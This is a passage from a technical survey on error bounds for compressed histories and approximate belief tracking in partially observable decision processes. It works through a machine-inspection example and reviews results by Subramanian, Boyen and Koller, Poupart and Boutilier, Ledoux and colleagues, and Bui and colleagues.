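The proof is by backward induction. No reward remains after the last step, so the error there is 0. Suppose the claim holds at step t + 1. At step t, the model's error in the immediate reward is at most ε, and its error in the value of the next summary is at most α_{t+1}. Errors in the probabilities of the next summaries change the expected value by at most ρ_{t+1}δ. These three bounds add up to α_t.

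The factor of 2 arises as it did for visible states, because the model's value estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the policy the planner chose. Subramanian and colleagues bound the second error by applying the same induction to the chosen policy.

If distance is measured in total variation and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss over the whole task is at most 2Tε + δT(T − 1)/2. This bound grows quadratically in T, as does the loss in the worst case that Kandemir and Çelikok constructed, so a better proof could improve the constants but not the order.

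An endless discounted process has no last step from which to start the induction. Subramanian and colleagues stop the process at a distant step, bound the rewards that could still follow, and let the stopping point recede. The result is

value loss ≤ 2(ε + γρδ)/(1 − γ)

Value loss here is relative to the best policy that uses the whole history, not to an agent that can see the hidden state. A perfect summary of the history therefore has no value loss, even if poor sensor readings make the agent perform badly.

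The machine inspection example shows how memory tightens the bound. Suppose the machine starts new and the inspector sees only its block. The summary is the block and the number of runs since the last repair, capped at K. When the count is below K, every prediction is exact. When it is at K, the true chance of a fault on the next run lies between its value after K runs and its limit of 0.1, and the model uses the midpoint.

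| Largest count K | Transition error δ | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (block only) | 0.100 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.16 |

The true loss is 0 in every row. Even with no memory, the limit is about half of the 1.65 found earlier for the same two blocks. The earlier figure covered the case where the machine is certainly worn, but no history of this machine makes that certain while it stays in OK. Using the midpoint also halves the largest error.

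### Discounted bounds for blocks and rounded beliefs

Merging visible states is a special case in which the summary is the block containing the current state. With total variation distance, the theorem gives the bound already used for the machine, which grows as 1/(1 − γ)². This is tighter by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) than Abel and colleagues' bound for similar rewards and transitions, which grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. It also depends on the number of blocks rather than the number of states.

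Rounding a belief is another way to compress the history. Suppose a planner tracks the exact belief but, when choosing an action, rounds every probability to a multiple of 1/n. Let κ be the largest total variation distance between a belief and its rounded version, which for m hidden states is about m/2n. For rewards of at most 1, François-Lavet and colleagues had bounded the loss by 2κ/(1 − γ)³. Subramanian and colleagues again gain a factor of 1/(1 − γ), with a bound of

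2κ/(1 − γ) + 6γκ/(1 − γ)²

The order in 1/(1 − γ) is right, but the constant 6 is too small. Putting the paper's estimates into its theorem gives 12. One step of the proof also assumes that two beliefs never move further apart when both are updated on the same signal. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, point out that this is false in general.

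The machine provides a counterexample. The distance between the belief that it is certainly new and the belief that it is equally likely to be new or worn is 1. If the operator runs the machine and the alarm sounds, the distance rises to 1.27, because the alarm must be false under the first belief and is probably a sign of wear or a fault under the second. If the alarm stays silent, the distance falls to 0.82. Zhu and Lu prove that the distance, averaged over the possible signals, can at most double. With that correction, the constant becomes 16.

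A direct calculation avoids the faulty step and gives a better result. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal value is a maximum of linear functions of the belief, with coefficients between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Moving the belief by κ therefore changes the value by at most κ/(2(1 − γ)), and the same limit applies to the expected value after an action. The planner pays this twice, once for rounding the present belief and once for rounding the next one. The expected reward is wrong by at most κ/2. The theorem then limits the loss to

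κ/(1 − γ) + 2γκ/(1 − γ)²

For γ = 0.9 this is 190κ, compared with 2,000κ for the bound by François-Lavet and colleagues. The difference matters in practice because the number of rounded beliefs grows quickly with n. Guaranteeing that the four-state machine loses at most 1 requires n = 4,000 and a grid of 10.7 billion beliefs under the older bound, but only n = 380 and 9.3 million beliefs under the newer one. If the modeller first merges the two faults, which loses nothing, about 33,000 beliefs are enough.

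All of these figures are for a planner that updates the exact belief. If the planner updates the rounded belief instead, each step starts from the previous step's error, and determining whether those errors fade requires a separate theory.

### The choice of distance

The theorem holds for many distances between distributions, but the choice determines what δ measures and what ρ multiplies it by.

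| Distance D | What it measures | What ρ is |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The sum of absolute differences in probability | Half the range of V̂ |
| Kantorovich | How far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other | The steepest slope of V̂ |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | The largest difference in the average of any function from a chosen smooth family | The size of V̂ as measured within that family |

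Total variation works well for a handful of blocks, but it is usually too strict for continuous summaries, such as beliefs or the internal vectors of a neural network. Suppose the next summary will be 0.48 and the model predicts 0.47. The two distributions have no point in common, so their total variation distance is 2, the largest possible, and it would be the same if the model had predicted 0.01. The Kantorovich distance between the distributions at 0.48 and 0.47 is 0.01.

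That leniency is justified only if similar summaries have similar values. Subramanian and colleagues use a known condition to ensure this. If γL_p is below 1, and a small change in the summary changes the model's reward by at most L_r times as much and its next-summary distribution by at most L_p times as much, then the slope of V̂ is at most L_r/(1 − γL_p). A slight change in the model can remove this limit. With γ = 0.95, the limit is 400L_r when L_p = 1.05, but the condition gives no limit when L_p = 1.06.

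Maximum mean discrepancy is convenient for training because a formula gives it directly from samples, without a search for the worst function. But the bound then requires ρ, the size of V̂ within the chosen family, which may be unknown or very large when a neural network represents V̂. A small δ in one distance is therefore evidence of a small loss only if the matching ρ has also been bounded.

### Certifying a model over every history

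ε and δ are suprema, so they bound the error after every possible history and for every action, including actions the final policy would never take. To certify a model, an engineer has to show that the error does not exceed these bounds after any history.

Checking these errors is feasible if the true POMDP is known and small, because every history leads to some belief and the engineer can bound the errors over all beliefs without listing the histories. This shortcut isn't available for a learned model. The machine has two actions and two signals, so after 20 steps there are 4²⁰ possible histories, more than a trillion. A million recorded runs of that length would contain fewer than one in a million of them, and most of those only once. A single occurrence gives one reward and one next observation, but the definition requires the expected reward and the full distribution over next observations.

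Subramanian and colleagues suggest learning an AIS by minimising a weighted average of the squared errors, but this average can be small even when δ is as large as possible. If the model fails completely after a history that occurs in one run in a million, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 test runs won't include that history.

Such a rare history has little effect on the expected return from the start, and the proof can be rewritten for that case with averages in place of suprema. The averages must be taken over the histories produced by two policies, the one that is best in the model and the one that is truly best, and the second is unknown. The data usually come from a third policy, such as that of a cautious operator who repairs the machine at the first alarm. Histories with several alarms in a row are then rare in the data, but they would be common under a policy that delays repair.

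An engineer therefore needs some property of the system that makes it possible to generalize from a finite set of measurements to all histories. Two results from 2026 assume that nearby states or beliefs behave similarly.

### Acting on an estimated block

A simple planner estimates which block the system is in, treats the estimate as certain, and follows the best plan for the abstract MDP. Bozkurt and colleagues bound this planner's loss over a finite number of steps by showing that the estimate is an approximate information state (AIS).

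They assume a distance between blocks and two smoothness functions, F_c and F_P, which are concave and never decrease. If two states lie in blocks at distance x, their costs under the same action may differ by at most F_c(x), and their distributions over the next block by at most F_P(x) in Kantorovich distance. Let η be the largest expected distance between the true block and the estimate, over all histories. The errors of the AIS are then

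ε = F_c(η), δ = F_P(η) + η

The extra η appears because the summary has to predict the next estimate, which may differ from the next block. When the estimates are perfect, η is 0 and only F_c(0) and F_P(0) remain. These measure how much states within a block differ, so the formula reduces to a bound for merging visible states.

The assumptions suit systems with a natural geometry. If a position sensor is accurate to within r and the modeller divides space into cells of radius R, then η is at most r + 2R. The assumptions also allow occasional large errors. A sensor that is normally accurate to 1 cm, but is off by up to 1 m with probability 0.01, has an η of about 2 cm. However, the probability of a large error must stay this low after every history. A sensor that stays broken once it breaks would violate this condition, because some histories make it nearly certain that the sensor has failed.

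The machine's states are categories with no such geometry, so mistaking one for the other is a large error, unlike being off by 2 cm. We set the distance between OK and FAULT to 1. After the alarm in the earlier example, the probability of a fault is 0.47, so even the better guess, OK, is wrong that often. If histories like this can occur at every step, the reward error alone adds 0.94 per step to the bound, and the transition error takes it past 1, the most that any policy can earn. The bound is then valid but too loose to be useful.

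### Learning from recorded histories

Zhu and Lu study an agent that cannot experiment and must use records of one policy to estimate how well another would do. Standard guarantees require that every history the new policy is likely to produce be reasonably common in the records, a condition called coverage. If each history counts as a separate state, this requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case.

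To address this, they group histories by belief. They choose a finite set of beliefs, called a cover, such that every belief that can arise is within κ of some member. Histories assigned to the same member form a block. The records then have to cover the blocks, and the worst-case requirement grows with the size of the cover instead of the number of histories. When the beliefs that arise fill only a small region, this requirement is far smaller.

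The method needs two assumptions. The policy's action probabilities must change by at most L_π times the distance between beliefs, and the value of the policy on the blocks by at most L_V times that distance. With rewards up to R, grouping then changes the estimated value by at most κ times

((L_π + 1)R + 2L_V)/(1 − γ) + (γL_π + 1)R/(1 − γ)²

With R = 1, γ = 0.9, L_π = 1 and L_V = 10, this factor is 410, so κ must be below 0.0025 to keep the error under 1.

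The assumption about values is mild for good policies, since the optimal value function satisfies it with a constant of R/(1 − γ). The assumption about actions is more restrictive than it looks. A policy that runs the machine when the probability of a fault is below some threshold, and repairs it otherwise, can take different actions at two almost identical beliefs, so its L_π can be arbitrarily large. Yet threshold policies are often the best ones. Zhu and Lu acknowledge that the constants can grow exponentially in the worst case, and limit their useful results to stable policies.

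They apply the framework to two estimation methods. The first learns action values by comparing each estimate with the reward and the estimate that follow it. It needs two independent next steps from the same belief, which are hard to get when the state is hidden and the data has already been collected. For belief spaces with a suitable smooth structure, the error bound shrinks with the eighth root of the number of records, so halving it takes 256 times as much data. Without grouping, however, the corresponding bound is infinite for an endless process.

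The second method learns a value function that takes future observations as its input. It requires Zhu and Lu to simplify only the policy, not the POMDP. If the policy's choices depend little on anything before the last few steps, the data need to cover only short windows rather than whole histories. Under their assumptions about how quickly the influence of older steps on the policy fades, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

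Neither method computes a belief. The cover is used only in the proof, because building it would require the hidden model, which the learner doesn't have. The theorem can explain why learning from records succeeds in a system with smooth beliefs, but an engineer who has only the records cannot calculate the size of the cover or check that the coverage condition holds.

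## Proofs about how error in a tracked belief builds up or fades

The bounds for rounded beliefs assumed an exact belief, but a monitor of a large system cannot store one. It has to simplify its belief at every step, so each update starts from a belief that already contains errors from earlier updates.

Boyen and Koller (2013; first presented in 1998) proved in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* that the expected error in the tracked belief stays bounded if the system's transitions are random enough.

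### How a random transition shrinks an error

They measure the error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true belief b and the approximate belief b̂:

D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ_s b(s) ln( b(s) / b̂(s) )

The KL divergence is 0 when the beliefs agree and grows when b̂ gives little probability to a state that is likely under b. If a machine is certainly new and the tracker gives that state a probability of 0.5, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. If the tracker gives it 0.01, the divergence is 4.6. Euclidean distance would not work here, because a single signal can enlarge it by any factor. A signal can also increase the KL divergence, but the average over the signals the system actually produces does not increase.

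The mixing rate μ is the least overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states:

μ = min over s₁, s₂ of Σ_s′ min( T(s′ | s₁), T(s′ | s₂) )

Boyen and Koller's theorem is that a transition multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − μ. The proof replaces the transition with two stages that have the same effect on the two beliefs:

1. With probability μ, the system jumps to a special "forget" state. Otherwise it stays where it is. Both beliefs now give the forget state probability μ, so it adds nothing to the divergence, and every other term has shrunk by the factor 1 − μ.
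2. The system moves to its next state. From the forget state, it moves in the same way under both beliefs. This stage is an ordinary random transition, which can never increase the divergence.

In the machine example, the next-state distributions of new and worn under "run" overlap by 0.1. If the machine is certainly new and the tracker assigns equal probability to new and worn, the theorem guarantees that running it cuts the divergence from 0.69 to at most 0.62, and the actual figure is 0.47. The divergence then rises to 1.00 if the alarm sounds and falls to 0.39 if it does not. The alarm is false here and sounds with probability 0.1, so the average divergence after the observation is 0.45.

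Now suppose that each simplification adds at most λ to the divergence. The latest error counts in full, the one before it has shrunk by 1 − μ, and so on, so the expected total is at most

λ + (1 − μ)λ + (1 − μ)²λ + … = λ/μ

With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the expected divergence is at most 0.1 however long the monitor runs. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance is then at most √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45.

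Checking λ directly requires the true belief. Boyen and Koller give a sufficient condition that doesn't, which is that the simplification must not understate any state's probability by more than a factor of e^λ. Merging states can easily violate this condition, because spreading a block's probability evenly over m states may understate one of them by a factor of m. The condition therefore gives only λ = ln m. For a block of two states and μ = 0.1, the bound is 6.9, which is too large to be useful.

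### Why persistent faults are the hard case

Under "repair", every state leads to new, so μ = 1 and a single repair removes all error. Under "run", a new machine stays new or becomes worn and a faulty machine stays faulty, so their next-state distributions do not overlap. This makes μ = 0 and the bound λ/μ infinite. The proof still shows that the expected error grows by at most λ per step, so if the operator repairs the machine every k steps, the expected error is at most kλ.

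Suppose the machine is badly faulty but the tracker gives this a probability of only 0.01 and otherwise believes the machine is new. The divergence is 4.6 before a run and still 4.6 after it, because the fault stays and the transition brings no new probability to that state in the tracker's belief. Contraction is therefore weakest for faults that persist, which are often the ones a monitor most needs to catch. (Persistence also increases the amount of data a learned monitor needs.)

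Merging states can hide this weakness. In the two-block model with equal weights, OK moves to FAULT with probability 0.1 and FAULT never changes, so μ = 0.1. The theorem then gives a finite bound, but only on the distance from an exact tracker of the two-block model. That tracker may itself be far from the true belief. For example, it gives a fault probability of 0.47 for a machine that has just been repaired.

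### Systems made of weakly connected parts

The mixing rate of a large system can be tiny even if every part mixes well. Boyen and Koller consider N independent switches that each flip with probability q at every step. Each switch has a mixing rate of 2q, but the rate for the whole system is at most (4q)^(N/2), because two states in which every switch differs are very unlikely to lead to the same next state. With q = 0.05 and 20 switches, each switch has a rate of 0.1, while the whole system has a rate of at most about one in ten million.

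A factored belief avoids this problem. It keeps a separate distribution for each part and treats the parts as independent. Boyen and Koller prove that if the parts evolve independently and the approximate belief is factored in the same way, the error shrinks at the rate of the slowest-mixing part. The true belief does not have to factor, and it usually doesn't, because signals make its parts dependent.

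If the parts interact, let r be the largest number of parts that any one part depends on, and q the largest number that any one part influences, counting itself in both cases. If every part has a mixing rate of at least μ, the rate for the whole system is at least (μ/r)^q. Influencing many parts lowers this bound more than depending on many, because the effect of an old value is gone only when it has faded from every part that the value influences.

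Boyen and Koller tested factored beliefs on two existing models and compared them with exact tracking. One model, for monitoring motorway traffic, has ten variables in two loosely connected groups of five. Over 1,000 steps, the divergence from the exact belief averaged 0.0007 and peaked at 0.065, with no sign of growth. Each step took 0.11 seconds, compared with 1.72 for exact tracking. The other model describes a water purification plant, which they split into three groups. Over 3,000 steps, the divergence averaged 0.006 and peaked once at 0.14, and tracking was 31 times faster than exact tracking. Letting the groups overlap reduced the average to 0.0015 and the peak to 0.018, but tracking was then only 13 times faster.

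They also tried three ways of grouping the traffic variables, with eight runs for each:

| Sizes of the groups | Lower limit on the mixing rate | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 |
| 3, 2, 4, 1 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 |
| 3, 3, 4, ignoring the model's structure | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The theory correctly predicted that the third grouping would do badly, since it cuts through strong connections. But it does not explain why the first did so well. With a mixing rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸, guaranteeing an average error of 0.0006 would require each simplification to add no more than 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Part of the gap may come from the signals. The theorem assumes only that they do not increase the error on average, while in the experiments the average error was typically much lower with signals than without.

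### When signals correct the error

The badly faulty machine's alarm sounds with probability 0.8, but the tracker considers an alarm unlikely. One signal therefore reduces the divergence from 4.6 to an average of 3.3, although the transition did not reduce it.

*The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2007) bases a guarantee on this effect. It defines the value of observation, written ω here, as the largest number such that any two beliefs a distance x apart predict signal distributions at least ωx apart. A sensor that shows the true state with probability 0.9 and a random state otherwise has ω = 0.9. An engineer can often raise ω by adding better sensors, whereas the mixing rate is usually a fixed property of the system. The result also covers models that are slightly wrong, as learned models are. The method mixes a little of the uniform distribution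 into the tracker's belief at every step to keep the tracker from becoming too sure of a mistake.

The full machine has ω = 0 because the alarm cannot distinguish new from worn. For the two blocks alone, ω is 0.7, and the proof also covers a block tracker whose transition probabilities are somewhat wrong. But with the machine's numbers, the proof's upper bound on the expected divergence is at least 1.25, no matter how much of the uniform distribution the tracker mixes in. The divergence of a monitor that always reported "50% OK, 50% FAULT" would never exceed 0.69.

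Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, prove that error in the starting belief fades exponentially under the same condition. If a tracker starts from the uniform distribution and then updates exactly, its expected distance from the true belief after t steps is at most (1 − ω⁴)ᵗ times the number of states. For ω = 0.7, this bound falls by 24% per step. A planner can therefore use only a short window of recent history. Golowich and colleagues criticise mixing assumptions because they have to hold for every action. A single action, such as "run", can easily violate them. Their own condition is also demanding, since ω can be positive only if there are at least as many possible signals as states.

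Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, replace it with a weaker condition. They require a rule that guesses the state from the latest signal alone and is right with probability at least p in every state. The machine meets this condition with p = 0.41. After silence, the rule guesses new and worn with probability 0.455 each, and the two faults with probability 0.045 each. After an alarm, it picks one of the two faults at random.

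The planner does not depend on old errors fading. It keeps a probability distribution over how many steps ago a guess was last correct, which is enough to approximate the belief from recent history. For any fixed p, planning time grows faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem but much more slowly than an exponential. This shows that a compact summary can work in systems where old errors fade slowly, but it does not bound the error of a monitor that simplifies its belief in some other way.

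### Why a close belief may still lead to a bad decision

McAllester and Singh (2013), in *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification*, convert Boyen and Koller's bound into a bound on value loss. For rewards between 0 and 1, and apart from the planner's own search error, the expected loss is at most

3√(2λ/μ) / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the bound is 134, although no policy can earn more than 10. Another bound does not require mixing, but it grows in proportion to time. If each simplification moves the belief by at most 0.0001 in total variation distance, this second bound passes 10 after about 73 steps.

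Poupart and Boutilier object to the approach itself. In Poupart and Boutilier (2013), in *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, they argue that a decision maker should simplify the belief in whatever way loses the least reward, even if the result is far from the true belief. Their example is a factory where one machine stamps four parts. The machine is faulty with probability 0.5, which makes faults in the parts correlated:

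| | Parts 1 and 2 | Parts 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a part is faulty, if the machine is faulty | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a part is faulty, if the machine is sound | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| True chance that both are faulty | 0.325 | 0.00625 |
| Same chance if the faults are treated as independent | 0.2025 | 0.005625 |
| Total variation error from assuming independence | 0.49 | 0.0025 |
| Reward lost | 0 | 1.0 |

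The factory decides separately whether to process part 1 and part 2, so only their individual fault probabilities matter. It processes parts 3 and 4 together, and loses 2,000 if both are faulty. The true expected reward for processing them is 2.3, so rejecting them for 3.3 is better, but processing appears to be worth 3.55 if their faults are treated as independent. Ignoring this correlation causes all of the loss, although the resulting error in the belief is almost 200 times smaller than the error from ignoring the correlation between parts 1 and 2. Choosing which correlation to keep by KL divergence, or by either of two other distances, therefore keeps the wrong one. Across 1,000 random probabilities for the machine's fault, keeping only the correlation between parts 1 and 2 led to a wrong action in 520 cases.

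### Using the value function to choose what to drop

A simplification matters only if it changes which plan looks best. Poupart and Boutilier solve the POMDP in advance, then find each plan's switch set, the plans that the simplification could make an agent choose instead. They test each pair of plans with a linear program. For factored beliefs, this test may include plans that the agent could never choose, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

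The loss from one switch is at most the largest difference between the two plans' values in any state. If B is the largest such loss over all switches, an agent that simplifies forever loses at most B/(1 − γ). Tracking the mixtures of plans the agent might follow if it switches repeatedly gives a tighter bound.

Their algorithm chooses a simplification by treating all variables as independent, then restoring one correlation at a time, starting with whichever reduces the bound most and repeating that choice at each step. In the factory, it kept the correlation between parts 3 and 4 and an earlier one needed to compute it, and the resulting decisions were optimal.

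The same method applies to merging states with fixed weights, and the switch sets are then exact. Suppose the machine's operator will see the true state from the next step onward. A tracker that treats OK as half new and half worn recommends repair once the probability of a fault exceeds 0.46. The right threshold is 0.53 if an OK machine is certain to be new and 0.36 if it is certain to be worn. Merging new and worn can therefore change the decision only when the fault probability is between 0.36 and 0.53, and the loss is at most 0.13. The state-by-state comparison gives a looser limit of 0.96. If the state stays hidden, the comparison must cover longer plans, because merging also affects how later alarms change the tracked belief.

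Solving so many linear programs is slow, so *Vector-space Analysis of Belief-state Approximation for POMDPs* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2013) replaces them with a geometric test. Dropping a given correlation can move the belief only in certain directions. If the difference between two plans' values is perpendicular to all of these directions, dropping the correlation cannot change which of the two plans looks better. The test compares plans only in pairs and ignores whether a third would beat both, so it can report switches that never happen. On a road maintenance problem, it cut the search from 345 seconds to 35 but raised the bound from 23.2 to 35.4. The average loss from a single simplification stayed at 0.0015. A faster variant of the full search skips the switch sets and looks for directions as close to perpendicular as possible.

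*Value-Directed Sampling Methods for Monitoring POMDPs* (Poupart, Ortiz and Boutilier, 2013) studies particle filters, which replace the belief with a random sample of states. The value of a plan is then estimated by averaging over the sample, and the number of particles needed depends on the range of plan values and the number of plans, not directly on the number of states. If values span 10 and there are 100 plans, about 1,400 particles are enough to choose a plan whose value is within 1 of the best with probability 0.9. The bound for repeated sampling also requires the best plan to be clearly better than the others at every step, so there is no useful bound in advance if near-ties keep recurring.

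They tested these methods on three problems with 32 to 128 states, starting from 5,000 random beliefs. The table gives the average loss over 15 steps, with the worst-case bound for the geometric search:

| Problem | Belief chosen at random | 20 particles | 160 particles | Geometric search | Bound for that search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee delivery | 1.65 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 13.1 |
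| Widget processing | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.022 | 0.052 | 8.4 |
| Road maintenance | 2.32 | 0.124 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 23.9 |

The bounds exceed the average losses by factors of about 160 to 3,400. In the coffee and widget problems, they are larger than the average loss from always taking the worst action, which was 8.0 and 5.8 respectively. The widget problem is a weak test, since acting on a random belief loses only 0.11. Drawing particles in batches and stopping once one plan was clearly ahead roughly halved the number of particles needed in the widget and road problems, but barely reduced it in the coffee problem.

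### When the output is a risk estimate

A monitor often has no value function. It reports a risk, such as the probability that the system will fail within the next ten steps. If g(s) is that probability from state s, the risk is Σ_s b(s) g(s). McAllester and Singh prove that the error in such an average is at most the largest score times the total variation distance between the beliefs. For a probability, the error is at most half that distance, so the expected error in the risk is at most √(λ/(2μ)). With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, this bound is 0.22. Reducing it to 0.01 with the same μ would require λ = 0.00002.

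The choice of g determines which correlations matter. The factory's planner can ignore the correlation between parts 1 and 2, but a monitor that warns when the probability that both are faulty exceeds 0.3 cannot. The true probability of 0.325 triggers a warning, but the estimate of 0.2025, which assumes independence, does not.

If the operator can assign numerical losses to missed failures and false alarms, the monitor again has a value function, with one plan for raising the alarm and another for staying silent. The value-directed methods then apply, and only errors that move the risk across the alarm threshold matter. Without those losses, the monitor needs accurate probabilities at every level of risk, so keeping the whole belief close to the true one is again a reasonable aim.

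Even then, a small average error may not be enough, because failures are rare. If the expected divergence is 0.1 and 1% of signal sequences lead to failure, the average divergence over those sequences could be as high as 10. With a divergence of 10, a monitor could report a risk of 0.00005 when failure is certain.

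## Experiments in tracking a system at several levels of detail

A monitor that only has to warn of faults needs one number, the probability of the block FAULT. It can track the full belief and add up the probabilities of the faulty states at each step. This sum is always exact, but it saves no work because the monitor must first update the full belief, which can take a million multiplications with 1,000 states. Alternatively, the monitor can run a coarse filter, which stores only the block probabilities and updates them with the abstract model. With ten blocks, an update takes about a hundred multiplications.

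### When a coarse filter is exact

Ledoux, White and Brushe (2008), in *On the Relationships Between Lumpability and Filtering of Finite Stochastic Systems*, prove when the cheaper method gives the right answer. Their models have no actions, so for the machine their test applies to "run" and "repair" separately. For every signal o and every block B′, the probability

P(next signal is o and next block is B′ | s)

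must be the same for all states s in a block. If it is, a fixed table of numbers for each signal updates the block probabilities correctly from any starting belief. If it is not, no such table works for every starting belief.

Merged states meet this condition if they have the same probability of moving to each block and all states within a block give each signal with the same probability. The machine's two faults qualify. Rewards don't matter here because tracking doesn't use them, although they do matter for bisimulation.

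New and worn fail the test. The table shows what can happen when the operator runs a machine that is in OK:

| Next block and signal | Machine is new | Machine is worn | Coarse filter, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK, alarm | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| FAULT, alarm | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| OK, silence | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| FAULT, silence | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The two alarm rows show the same fault probabilities as before: 0 for a new machine, 0.67 for a worn one and 0.47 from the coarse filter.

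The size of the error depends on how long ago the last repair was. Suppose the operator repairs the machine, runs it several times in silence and then hears a first alarm:

| Silent runs before the alarm | Exact fault probability | Coarse filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the coarse monitor would stop the machine in all five cases, and the exact monitor only in the last two. The coarse monitor's error is larger when two alarms in a row come straight after a repair. It treats the first alarm as evidence of a fault that cannot yet have happened, and the second then raises its estimate to 0.90, when the true probability is 0.14. Boyen and Koller's contraction theorem doesn't limit these errors, because they come from the two-block model itself.

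The values in the exact column rise towards 0.54 because a long silent period leaves a working machine equally likely to be new or worn, which is what the coarse filter assumes. Ledoux and colleagues give a weaker condition that covers such cases. It requires some set of proportions within each block that stays the same after every step and every signal. An even split between new and worn meets this condition for "run", because new keeps 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the probability and worn gets 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. If new and worn start out equally likely, the coarse filter is therefore exact until somebody repairs the machine, and until then halving the probability of OK gives the exact probabilities of new and worn.

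The definition of a mergeable hidden model has needed a correction. *Lumpable Hidden Markov Models* (White, Mahony and Brushe, 2000) compared merged states only by their probabilities of moving to other blocks. That is enough when the state is visible, because the remaining probability stays within the block. When there are signals, the states may also differ in which signals they give while staying in the block. Suppose new machines stayed new and worn ones stayed worn, but new machines set off false alarms with probability 0.1 and worn ones with probability 0.4. The machine would never move between blocks, so the older definition would allow the new and worn states to be merged. Yet if a machine is equally likely to be faulty or not, an alarm raises the probability of a fault to 0.89 when the machine would otherwise be new, but only to 0.67 when it would otherwise be worn.

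White and colleagues also propose a filter for models that only roughly meet the condition. They replace the transition matrix with the closest matrix on the blocks. A first pass uses this matrix to find the most probable block, and a second pass uses that block to reduce the work of updating the detailed states. The first pass can pick the wrong block. For example, if two alarms come straight after a repair, the machine's coarse filter would choose FAULT, and a second pass confined to that block would leave out the states that hold 86% of the true probability.

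### Inferring a plan from noisy movements

Summing a fine belief avoids these errors but requires a way to handle a very large number of fine states. *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2002) describes a way to do this for a monitor that estimates where a person is going.

The model describes behaviour as a stack of policies, each of which calls policies at the level below. The simulated building has eight rooms in two wings. A top-level policy for leaving the building by the north exit calls policies for leaving a wing by a particular door. The wing policies call policies for leaving a room by a particular door, and the room policies choose single steps on a 5 × 5 grid. Each policy specifies where it can start, where it may stop and with what probability, and how likely it is to choose each lower policy in each state.

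One time step works as follows:

1. The lowest policy chooses a move, and the person's position changes, with some randomness.
2. The lowest policy may end at the new position. A higher policy can end only if the one it called has just ended.
3. The lowest policy still running chooses a new policy for the level below, which chooses one in turn, down to the next move.
4. The observer receives a noisy reading of the position.

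The full hidden state consists of the person's position, the whole stack of policies, and a record of which policies have just ended. Position alone is not a Markov state here, because two people in the same doorway may be heading for different exits. The probability of a top-level policy is the sum of the probabilities of all stacks that contain it.

The number of stacks grows exponentially with the number of levels. With four options at each of ten levels, there are more than a million. To avoid storing them all, Bui and colleagues prove that once we know a policy, where it started and when it started, the policies above it give no further information about the policies below it or the present position. So if the observer knew the whole path and when each policy ended, the belief over stacks would reduce to a chain of small tables, each linking one level to the next. In this example, the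 tables would need about 160 numbers.

The observer knows neither of those things, so the method guesses them by sampling. It is a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter, which samples some of the hidden variables and calculates the rest exactly. Each particle holds one possible path, one possible record of when policies ended, and the exact chain of tables that follows from them. At each new reading, the filter

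1. multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that its chain gave to the reading,
2. samples the particle's next position and the levels that ended, taking the reading into account, and
3. updates the chain exactly.

The filter estimates any level by taking the weighted average over the particles' chains. Because it no longer samples the policies, its estimates have less variance. For the same number of independent samples, calculating part of the answer exactly can never increase the variance.

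An update changes only the levels whose policies have just ended. If high-level policies rarely end, the average update time per particle is roughly constant, however many levels there are. Making a prediction takes time proportional to the number of particles times the number of levels. An ordinary particle filter takes time of the same order, but it has to sample a policy at every level, so its accuracy tends to fall as levels are added.

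Bui and colleagues compared the two filters on simulated walks through the building, where each reading could fall in a cell next to the true one. They ran each filter 50 times and measured how much its estimates varied from run to run. The ordinary filter would need about 680 particles to bring the standard deviation down to 0.01, and the Rao-Blackwellised one about 30. Each of those 30 takes longer to update, so computing time fell by a factor of about eight. Both filters used the policies that had generated the walks, so the comparison measures sampling noise in a correct model and does not test the effect of errors in the model. It also used only one hierarchy, with three levels, so the claim that accuracy does not depend on the number of levels is supported by the theory and not by this experiment.

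The second test used six cameras covering a corridor, a computer laboratory and two offices. The cameras gave about two position readings per second, which the system processed in real time on two computers of the time. The Rao-Blackwellised filter was about five times as efficient as the ordinary one. In one example, a person stood near a server, and the system at first gave equal probability to "using the server" and "passing through". As the person stayed there, it gave more probability to "using the server", which was correct.

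These examples follow only two people, and there is no count of correct and mistaken inferences over a larger group. The first person's example also shows how the hierarchy limits what the monitor can infer. While that person was in the laboratory, the estimated probability of leaving by the left entrance hardly changed for about 260 readings. Bui and colleagues had defined only one policy for the laboratory at the middle level, so nothing the person did there could affect the prediction. If people who visit the printer last usually leave by the right entrance, this model cannot represent that pattern.

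The model also assumes that a person follows one top-level plan at a time and chooses each step based only on their current position. A person who interrupts one errand for another violates the first assumption. The filter divides all the probability among the plans on its list, even if the person is doing something that isn't on the list.

### Tracking a robot's corridor and position

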